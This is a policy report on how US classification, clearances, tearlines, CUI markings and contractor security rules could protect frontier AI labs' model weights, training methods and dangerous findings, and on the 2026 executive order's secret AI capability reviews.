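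Accreditation and the higher RAND levels call for some of the same measures, such as vetting staff, restricting access and isolating computers. But an official accredits a particular room or system to protect the government's information, while the RAND levels cover every place an attacker could get the weights. A copy in a SCIF might be very well protected, but an attacker could still target the same weights elsewhere if the company also kept them on thousands of commercial servers.

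A SCIF may be better suited to protecting the training method (d), at least while people discuss it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level approach to methods and know-how, and identifies 44 ways to attack them. A spy may learn a method from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and SCIF rules are designed to prevent both. But RAND points out that methods exist in code, documents and people's heads, so the lab would have to protect much more than its meeting rooms. RAND thinks many frontier developers may already take the basic precautions.

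The government could use its buying power to extend protection beyond the enclave. Mitch and colleagues studied existing security regimes, including the rules for classified contractors and FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. One of their proposals would extend FedRAMP to AI, so developers would have to meet security standards before agencies could use their models. They rate the likely security as medium because a lab could avoid the standards by not selling to the government, and very strict standards might encourage that. They expect a law covering every developer of high-risk models to provide the most protection, but at the highest cost to the industry.

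Several labs have tightened security without such a law. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and has separate areas for private and public meetings. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic says it vets staff strictly and monitors for insider threats.

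The investigation also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, which SCIF inspections are meant to catch. None of the three companies appears to have announced an accredited SCIF for its own research. Their restricted areas don't need a government sponsor, and foreign researchers can work in them, but nobody may discuss classified intelligence there.

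## What would the government share with cleared lab staff?

Clearances and secure rooms also let the government share secrets with a lab. The most useful secrets would probably be warnings about spies and the results of classified tests on the lab's own models. But a handful of cleared people can't secure a large company, so much depends on what they may tell colleagues without clearances. A timely unclassified warning will often help more than a full classified briefing a week later.

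### Why labs want the intelligence

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had hidden it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on October 9 and charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarizes a Justice Department press release. Prosecutors allege that OpenAI's security staff found a second device in his bag on October 5. He is presumed innocent, and his defense has asked the public to withhold judgment.

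OpenAI found the first device itself, apparently without a tip from an intelligence agency. The case is therefore good evidence that labs face spying from inside, but not that classified warnings would stop it. Researchers quoted in DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter limits on what employees can reach, which a lab can impose without clearances.

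Suppose surveillance showed that someone close to an AI company's chief executive was passing information to Beijing. The company would badly want to know, but an agency would be reluctant to share the surveillance because it would show whom the agency is watching and how.

Labs are hiring people who know counterintelligence. Anthropic filled 33 counterintelligence roles in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI filled 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia filled 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Ma takes the figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. They count jobs by function, so not everyone hired is a former intelligence officer.

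Some of the labs' senior recruits are former intelligence or FBI officials. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024 and hired Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, to run corporate security in 2025. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. Constantin reports that Anthropic has also recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. The company's stock market filing warned of applicants using false identities. Former officers can't demand intelligence from their old agencies, but they know whom to call and what an agency is likely to release. Some may still be eligible for a clearance without a new investigation.

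### How secrets reach private companies now

The fastest way to share a secret in full is a one-time **read-in**. An agency checks someone quickly, has them sign a nondisclosure agreement and briefs them in a secure government room. Once officials agree to a read-in, it can happen within days. In 2013 an FBI official told Reuters that the bureau had given temporary clearances to scores of bank executives so that it could brief them about attacks on their websites. Obama's classification order also allows emergency briefings for people who aren't eligible for access, but only to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The theft of a model might not qualify. The briefing doesn't declassify the information, so an executive alarmed by it may be unable to tell colleagues why.

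A **tearline** is a version of a classified report that an agency writes for people with a lower clearance or none. It gives the substance but leaves out the source. The name comes from a line on the page where a reader could tear off the shareable part below. If an agency learned from an intercepted call that a technician had been bribed, the tearline might be a warning that "foreign actors may target hosting providers' staff."

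A tearline can go out the same day as the report if analysts write the two together. It takes longer if a company has to ask for one later, because the agency that collected the intelligence must approve the wording. Everyone at the lab, which may include foreign engineers, can read an unclassified tearline unless the agency limits its distribution. But the details an engineer would need to work out which account to check would often expose the source.

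The Department of Homeland Security runs a clearance program for staff at companies that operate critical infrastructure. The staff don't need a government contract, but a federal official has to nominate them. A 2010 executive order caps their access at the Secret level unless the sponsoring agency finds a need for more. They usually read classified documents on government premises, because a company must meet the industrial security rules to keep them. The program could suit a lab that wants warnings but no defense work, if the department accepts that the lab belongs to a critical sector such as information technology. The lab would probably wait months for its first briefing because applicants go through a background investigation.

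**Information sharing and analysis centers** are industry bodies, mostly nonprofits, through which companies warn each other about attacks. Banks founded one of the first in 1999. When a member reports an attack, the center removes the victim's name and passes on technical details, such as the internet addresses the attackers used. Automated feeds can do this in minutes. Most of the material is unclassified, so members can share it easily, but it seldom includes what a spy agency has learned about the attacker's plans. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed a center for AI.

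This exchange relies partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits and disclosure rules when they share threat data. GOLD EAGLE, which the administration announced in July 2026 as a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws with AI companies' help, depends on the same protections. The protections were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed them, according to a court brief by the watchdog group Protect Democracy, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). A lab should check that they are still in force before it hands over its logs.

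Auditors have criticized how the government shares cyber threat information with companies. In a 2010 GAO survey, nearly all private-sector respondents wanted timely, usable warnings about cyber threats, but only about a quarter said they were getting them. The Homeland Security inspector general found in 2022 that most entries in the department's automated feed lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. A 2024 audit found that the number of entries had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, and that participants had dropped from 304 to 135.

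These audits didn't cover AI labs, and the two later ones examined an unclassified feed rather than secret briefings. Briefings are harder to evaluate because there is little to count when a theft doesn't happen. Still, the complaint about missing context would probably apply to tearlines too.

### What the June 2026 order keeps secret

The June order on AI security created another kind of secret that a lab might want to see, the government's assessment of its models. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so a lab has no right to see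 its own results, let alone the test questions or the threshold.

Under the order, developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Many accounts describe this as a month before public release, but the public could wait considerably longer. While officials have access, they must protect the model's confidentiality and the company's intellectual property.

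The order says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions how voluntary the process is, calling it a system of "soft compliance" in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. The order against Anthropic's models that same month supports her view.

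Taking part carries some risk for the lab. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects officials to ask more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and warns that collecting such details in federal systems could attract attackers. The review also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model wouldn't be covered just because it could write the pathogen protocol (c) or reveal the nuclear design detail (a). Whether finding a cipher weakness (b) counts as a cyber capability depends on a benchmark that the public can't read.

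### Presidential help for willing companies

Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work. One paragraph, on protecting the labs, gave the defense and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing" companies.

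The help may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which experts attack AI systems, personnel vetting, research the companies couldn't do alone, and better security for data centers. The memorandum singles out the threat of distillation, which is copying a model through its answers. In April the White House had accused China of doing this on an "industrial scale," according to GovExec (2026).

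The memorandum doesn't give anyone a clearance, create an exception to the eligibility rules, or require agencies to share any particular warning. According to a commentary in Small Wars Journal, cleared AI specialists already help evaluate and harden commercial models under an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic, but other reports don't appear to confirm this.

Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but they can grant waivers of up to a year for listed reasons, including threat intelligence sharing. The government could therefore stop buying a lab's products and still warn it about spies. That would be sensible, since a foreign government could use stolen weights regardless of the lab's relationship with the Pentagon.

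### Who at the lab would need a clearance?

Most of the people involved wouldn't need a clearance. Engineers can give the government access to a model, answer questions about it and install security fixes without learning anything classified. A lab would need a few cleared people who understand the technical details and have the authority to act on them.

| Person at the lab | What they would need from the government | Clearance needed? |
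|---|---|---|
| Head of security | Who is targeting the lab, and how | Yes |
| Senior engineer responsible for model weights | Which systems are at risk | Yes |
| Head of dangerous-capability testing | Details of the NSA's assessment | Yes, if the NSA shares more than an unclassified result |
| Executive who can delay a release | Enough to weigh the cost against the danger | Probably |
| Engineers who set up government access to the model | Technical instructions | No |
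| Engineers who install the fixes | Unclassified instructions | No |

A second cleared person in each of the first two jobs would be useful, because a warning may arrive while the first is on vacation. The clearance level they would need is uncertain, because the order doesn't say how highly the benchmarks are classified. A Secret clearance from the Homeland Security program wouldn't cover a report based on the NSA's most closely held sources.

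Clearing only security staff would be a mistake, because a former FBI agent may understand a spy's methods but not know that the lab keeps an old copy of its weights on a test server. Citizenship also limits who can be cleared, so the engineer who knows the storage system best may not be eligible.

### What can a cleared employee tell the engineers?

A cleared employee can safely share with the rest of the lab whatever the agency has approved for release, along with anything the lab already knew from its own records or public sources. Paraphrasing classified information doesn't make it safe to share. If an agency tells the employee in secret that an account is compromised, and the employee types "check account 14" into the lab's ticketing system, that instruction may reveal the secret and put classified information on an ordinary network.

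It therefore makes sense for the employee to agree on the wording with the agency before leaving the briefing room. The employee can ask the agency to approve a list of actions without explanations, such as replacing certain passwords by Friday. A broader fix may also disguise the target. If the engineers reset every maintenance account instead of one, they do more work but learn much less about which account worried the NSA.

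Test results create a different problem. Suppose the NSA tells the cleared head of testing that a model can attack one type of industrial controller through a flaw that only the NSA knows about. The uncleared training team can't see the flaw or the model's successful answer. The team could train the model to refuse a wide range of questions about controllers, but then engineers who protect power stations would lose a helpful tool. The NSA could rerun its test after each change and report only whether the model passed. The team would still gradually learn something about the flaw from the results, so the NSA might limit the number of attempts.

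Anyone who sees the test questions should not help train the lab's models. If the lab trains a model on those questions, even by accident, a good score no longer means the model is safe.

### A warning about a planned theft

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message showing that a foreign intelligence service has recruited a technician at a data-center company that hosts a lab's models. The technician plans to copy the weights on Saturday, using a backup account. The NSA's report on the message is Top Secret because it reveals whose messages the agency can read.

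1. On Monday, officials decide whether to warn the lab at all, since a sudden change in its security could tip off the spies. Intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people when they learn of a plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, but that duty doesn't extend to stolen software.
2. On Tuesday, the NSA approves a tearline saying that foreign actors may try to copy AI models through hosting companies' backup systems. An FBI agent reads it to the lab's head of security over the phone.
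3. The lab's engineers begin checking several hundred backup accounts at four hosting companies. They expect to need two weeks.
4. On Wednesday, the head of security, who has the right clearance and intelligence access, reads the full report in a SCIF at an FBI office and learns which company and account are involved.
5. Before the head of security leaves, the NSA approves an instruction to reset the backup accounts at three of the companies by Friday and save their logs. Adding two companies that aren't involved helps protect the source.
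6. On Thursday, an engineer points out that the fourth company holds newer weights and asks why it isn't first. The head of security can't answer and has to rely on the engineer's trust.
7. On Friday, the saved logs show that one account tested a large transfer the previous weekend. The engineers found this in the lab's own records, so the lab can use it to block the technician and can give it to the FBI.

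The FBI might prefer to let the technician keep some access while it gathers evidence. The lab would then have to balance a possible prosecution against the risk of losing its weights, and the cleared executive couldn't explain the choice to uncleared board members.

If no one at the lab had been cleared, it would have stopped at the third step and probably wouldn't have reached the right account by Saturday. The clearance was valuable because it let the lab learn where to look first. A tearline that named the three companies would have been almost as useful and would have reached the engineers a day sooner. A lab negotiating a partnership with the NSA should therefore ask for faster and more specific tearlines as well as clearances.

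### Can outsiders judge a secret test?

The White House finished its voluntary review framework by August 1 and showed it to selected companies. 高 reports that representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, went through it at a closed meeting on August 4. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of these talks, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the document, arguing that secrecy favors the biggest labs, which know the rules that others have to guess.

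Outside researchers may have lost another source of information. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the Commerce Department's AI testing center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. His letter does not treat the reports as confirmed (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If the center has stopped, experts outside the government and the labs can't compare its results with their own tests. They would have no way to notice if a benchmark missed a serious danger or caused a harmless model to be held back.

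Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework on September 1. It argued that the June order classifies only the benchmarking process, not the 30-day review or the choice of trusted partners. It also argued that the framework itself appears to be unclassified, because officials had shown it to private companies. Screenshots in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show that the first release, 132 pages from the White House science office, was almost entirely redacted.

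In its fullest reply, on October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said it couldn't release even part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include the seven-page framework, dated July 31. For the framework, officials cited the exemptions for classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged government communications.

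The classification exemption is hard to reconcile with the August meeting. If the whole framework was classified by then, the company representatives should have had clearances and a need to know. If only part of it was classified, the government should be able to release the rest unless the other exemptions apply. Officials could also have classified it after the meeting, which the classification order allows in some circumstances. The court may have to decide whether the exemptions apply.

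The government has sound reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Published questions would soon end up in training data, and some might reveal software flaws that the NSA hasn't fixed or wants to exploit. Publishing an exact threshold would let a developer tune a model to score just below it. These reasons apply much less to the length of a review, the process for choosing trusted partners or the number of models held back.

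De Mooy's proposal to publish the capabilities that trigger a review would divide the material in roughly this way. A developer could then predict before the end of a training run whether its model would be covered. Officials could add a rough public threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, although a developer can improve a model a great deal after training without crossing it. De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

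The public still wouldn't know whether the secret benchmark is any good. The government could clear a few independent scientists to examine it and let them publish a general verdict. Readers would have to trust the scientists, who couldn't show their evidence but would have less reason than the NSA or the labs to overlook a bad test.

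## Would a lighter marking such as CUI be enough?

Only a few people at a lab can see a classified warning. Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is a weaker marking for unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. People don't need a clearance to see it, so an agency could share it with a whole engineering team. But CUI doesn't cover a finding that a lab made for itself and keeps on its own servers. It is also better suited to instructions for fixing a problem than to the details of a dangerous discovery.

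### How the marking works

President Obama created the CUI program in November 2010 with Executive Order 13556 (Federal Register, 2010). Until then, agencies had used their own labels for sensitive documents, an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" in the order's words. The order replaced them with a single public list of categories, the CUI Registry. The program is still active, and ISOO (2026) issued new guidance on it in September.

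Under the program's regulation, eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), information must meet two conditions to count as CUI. The government must create or possess it, or someone else must do so on the government's behalf. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must also require or specifically permit agencies to control that type of information. An agency head's general authority isn't enough, so the NSA's director couldn't designate all AI-assisted cryptography as CUI by writing a memo.

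CUI is either Basic or Specified. For CUI Basic, the underlying law requires agencies to protect the information but doesn't specify how, so a standard set of rules applies. For CUI Specified, the law sets some handling rules itself.

To mark a document as CUI, someone authorized to handle the information decides that it fits a category, writes "CUI" at the top of the page and identifies the responsible agency. A CUI Specified document also needs an abbreviation for its category. None of this requires original classification authority, so an agency could mark a report within minutes of receiving it.

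Agencies should remove CUI controls as soon as practicable once the information no longer needs them. The marking alone doesn't let officials refuse a public records request, because they still need an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2026 the Defense Department asked Congress for the power to withhold CUI from such requests, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

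### Why the lab's own copy isn't CUI

The CUI regulation expressly excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems, unless it came from the government or someone created or held it for the government. This is clearer than the classification order, in which the meaning of "control" is open to dispute.

When a lab sends the NSA a report on a cipher weakness, the NSA can mark its copy as CUI if the report fits a category. Possessing the information is enough, even if the NSA doesn't own or control the mathematics. The lab's original notes remain unmarked, just as they remain unclassified under the executive order.

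Information that an agency sends to a lab can be CUI, but the CUI rules bind the lab only through an agreement, such as a contract, grant or information-sharing arrangement. If the agency needs to share CUI and can't get an agreement, it must tell the lab that the government "strongly encourages" it to protect the information. A lab that ignored this advice wouldn't violate the CUI rules.

### Which categories could hold the four findings?

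Almost any confidential report from a lab could fit the CUI registry's category for proprietary business information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authorization. The category helps keep officials from leaking the lab's information, but it doesn't stop the lab from publishing that information itself, even if doing so endangers the public.

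**(a) The nuclear design detail** can't be CUI if it is Restricted Data, because CUI excludes classified information. If the Energy Department has declassified the detail, a separate marking for sensitive nuclear information might apply.

**(b) The cipher weakness** has the most options. The CUI registry has a category for vulnerabilities in information systems, which most clearly fits an agency's list of its own exposed computers. Another category covers export-controlled information. A lab could also submit the finding to the Department of Homeland Security under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which protects information that companies volunteer about the security of systems such as power grids and banks. Officials can't release a qualifying submission under the Freedom of Information Act, and a federal employee who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year.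 The lab can still publish its own copy.

**(c) The pathogen protocol** might count as export-controlled if it covers a pathogen and production method on the Commerce Department's list. There doesn't appear to be a general CUI category for dangerous biological methods. If a lab planned to publish a protocol that wasn't export-controlled and sent it to the government, officials could struggle to find a CUI category for it.

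**(d) The training method** would normally be proprietary business information. It could become export-controlled if Commerce imposed a license requirement, as it did for Anthropic's models in June 2026. Without that requirement, CUI would do little more than require officials to keep the method confidential.

The gap is therefore widest for a biological finding that is dangerous, noncommercial and not on the export list. The Information Security Oversight Office could add a category to the registry, but only if an existing law, regulation or government-wide policy supported it. Even then, the new category wouldn't cover the lab's own copy.

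### What a contractor has to do

A lab that receives CUI under a contract must secure the computers that hold it. The usual standard is NIST SP 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency. Defense contractors follow the second revision, which has 110 requirements on matters such as who can log in, what records the system keeps and how the company handles a break-in.

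The Defense Department checks compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Department of War's *About CMMC*, which uses the department's new name, describes two levels now in use:

- **Level 1** covers ordinary contract information that isn't meant for the public. The company assesses itself every year against 15 requirements.
- **Level 2** covers CUI. The company assesses itself against all 110 requirements every three years and affirms each year that it still complies.

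A second phase, due to begin on November 10, 2026, would have required outside assessors to certify many contractors that handle CUI. The department suspended it on July 13. In May, Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026) had reported that only about 100 assessment organizations existed and that experts thought the program needed thousands. A task force has since proposed short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

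The 110 requirements still apply. McDermott's *FAR Council speeds up CUI Rules while DoW slows down* (2026) warns that many large contractors also demand certification from their subcontractors, so the suspension may not help a lab that works under one of them.

When the Defense Department wrote the program's rules, it estimated that a larger company would spend about $49,000 over three years to assess itself, or about $118,000 if it needed an outside certification. These estimates leave out the cost of meeting the requirements, because the department assumed that contractors already met them. A frontier lab could easily afford either amount, but a start-up might not want to spend it on one small contract. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate of more than $7 billion in compliance costs for small businesses.

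Civilian agencies may soon impose similar duties. In June 2026 the council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed a government-wide clause on CUI. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) explains the main changes:

- Agencies would complete a standard form for each contract, listing the CUI that the contractor should expect to handle.
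- Contractors would follow the third revision of NIST SP 800-171. A lab with both defense and civilian customers might have to satisfy two versions.
- They would report a breach within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days.
- Cloud services that handle CUI would need security equivalent to "moderate," the middle tier of FedRAMP's cloud approvals.

Because of the cloud requirement, an AI company's engineers might have to run a copy of its commercial model on separate, compliant servers if they wanted to use it to analyze CUI. The clause wouldn't apply to a contract solely for a commercial off-the-shelf product, so selling an agency the same chatbot the company sells to other customers might not trigger it.

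Starks (2026) reported on October 7 in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that the civilian rules were nearly complete. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

Another proposal would extend some of the foreign-ownership checks for classified work to unclassified contracts. Defense contractors would have to disclose foreign ownership, control or influence on unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, and possibly take steps to limit it, according to Skadden's *Big changes coming for government contractors* (2026). A lab with foreign investors might therefore face these checks even if its work were only marked CUI.

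### Can non-citizens see CUI?

People who aren't US citizens can often receive CUI. The general test is whether access furthers a "lawful Government purpose," meaning an activity that the government authorizes or recognizes as within its legal powers or those of bodies such as state police. The regulation doesn't require recipients to be citizens, and it allows agencies to share CUI with foreign organizations. A Canadian engineer could therefore use CUI to help fix a vulnerable system if the contract allowed it.

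There are two main exceptions. The law behind a category may limit access, as export control law does for many foreign nationals. The designating agency can also add a limited dissemination control, such as "NOFORN," which bars anyone who isn't a US citizen. A permanent resident could see ordinary export-controlled CUI but not a document marked NOFORN. A lab can't add this restriction to an agency's document without the agency's permission.

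In the earlier example, only two people on the 40-person cryptography team could start the most sensitive classified work within three months. If the project used only ordinary CUI, all 40 might be able to start once the lab had signed an agreement and secured its computers. If the NSA marked everything NOFORN, the 24 citizens could still start without waiting for clearances.

### Two markings that reach further

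Two older markings now appear in the CUI Registry but have their own statutes. They are useful comparisons because both can bind people who haven't signed a government contract.

**Sensitive Security Information**, which protects transportation, includes airlines' security programs, assessments of ports' weaknesses and technical details of airport screening equipment. The Transportation Security Administration's rules directly bind airlines, airports, ports and others in the industry, even for documents they wrote themselves. The rules also bind people who receive the information for approved security work.

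An AI lab that independently found a way to fool an airport scanner probably wouldn't fall under these rules, but a lab that the agency had hired to test the scanner would. The marking therefore covers some private information, but mainly in an industry that the government already regulates.

**Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information** covers certain details about nuclear weapons, facilities and their security. Under section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act, the energy secretary can forbid its unauthorized release if the release could significantly increase the risk of someone illegally making a nuclear weapon, stealing nuclear material or sabotaging a facility. The category can include weapon information that the Energy Department has declassified.

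The penalties can apply to anyone who breaks the rules, including people who obtain the information without permission. But the department's regulation is about government information. Officials could plausibly argue that the marking covered a model's answer if the model reproduced a controlled government document, but their case would be much weaker if the model worked out something new.

| | Classification under the executive order | CUI | Sensitive Security Information | Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information |
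|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal trigger** | An authorized official finds that release could damage national security | The information fits a registry category based on an existing law, regulation or policy | The information comes from security work, and its release would harm transport security or reveal private or confidential information | The information is on a listed nuclear subject, and its release would significantly raise the risk of illegal weapons, theft or sabotage |
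| **Whom it binds** | Officials, contractors and others who accept access | Agencies, and private parties through agreements | Transport companies directly, and people given access | Anyone with authorized access, and people who gain it without permission |
| **Penalty** | Loss of access or job; prison under separate criminal laws | None of its own; other laws or the contract may provide one | Civil penalties; discipline for federal employees | Civil penalties, with prison possible for willful violations |
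| **Access rule** | Clearance, signed agreement and need to know | Lawful government purpose, plus any added limits | Need to know; officials may require a background check | Need to know for official or authorized work |
| **Speed** | Quick to mark, but new readers may wait months for clearances | Minutes to mark; sharing can begin once safeguards are in place | Immediate for types listed in the rules | Quick once a trained official has reviewed it |

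Congress could model a lighter AI secrecy law on the rules for Sensitive Security Information. The law could name a few types of information, such as assessments of how to steal a frontier model's weights, and require large labs to protect that information even if they produced it themselves. The government wouldn't have to clear everyone at the labs. But stopping a researcher from publishing an independent discovery would raise the same First Amendment problems as a classification law.

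### The case for CUI

The strongest argument for CUI is speed. When thousands of organizations have to replace a weak cipher, few of the engineers involved need the details of the attack. Most need to know which products to change, in what order, and how to tell whether an attacker has already used the weakness. An agency could share this guidance as CUI within days, while clearing the engineers would take most of a year.

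CUI could also make classified warnings more useful. An intelligence agency could write an unclassified version of a warning, called a tearline, mark it as CUI, and share it with a lab that agrees not to publish it. Engineers could then discuss the warning on suitably protected company systems rather than rely on one executive who had read the full report.

Mistakes are also easier to correct, because more people can read the document and notice them, and agencies must have a process for challenging a marking. Whistleblowers can also have more legal protection under CUI. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was canceling marshals' missions on some overnight flights. His agency fired him for disclosing Sensitive Security Information, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that whistleblower law could protect the disclosure, because only a regulation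 had forbidden it. That law wouldn't have protected him if he had given the reporter classified information.

### The case against it

The sanctions for mishandling CUI are weak. A contractor that does so can lose its contract or be barred from future ones. If it lied about its security, it may also owe money under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that defraud the government. Mayer Brown notes that false statements about these security requirements have often led to investigations and settlements. But these penalties would do little to deter a lab that doesn't need government business, or an employee who plans to leave the country with a file.

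Agencies can also overuse CUI, because they don't have to show that disclosure would damage national security and the registry has more than a hundred categories. The regulation counts unjustified marking as misuse, but that hasn't prevented confusion. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that contractors and defense leaders identified the government's marking practices as a primary operational problem. If agencies marked every AI evaluation as CUI, outside researchers would lose access to results that could safely be public, and engineers might stop noticing which warnings mattered.

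CUI's biggest weakness is that it offers little protection from a capable spy. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that "compliance doesn't equal security," because an assessment shows only how well a company is protected on a particular day. The normal CUI standard is meant for information whose leak would do serious but not severe harm. An agency can add stricter requirements from SP 800-172, which NIST wrote to protect against advanced attackers, but it usually needs an agreement to do so. Wider access to CUI also gives a foreign intelligence service more people to bribe and more computers to break into.

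CUI therefore isn't enough for a working cipher attack or the hardest step of a pathogen protocol. A small group should hold those details under much stronger protection, whether or not the government can classify them. CUI makes more sense for the fixes. For example, companies that screen synthetic DNA orders could receive a list of sequences to watch for without learning how to combine them. Some of those companies and their scientists are foreign, so a NOFORN marking could keep the list from people able to stop a dangerous order.
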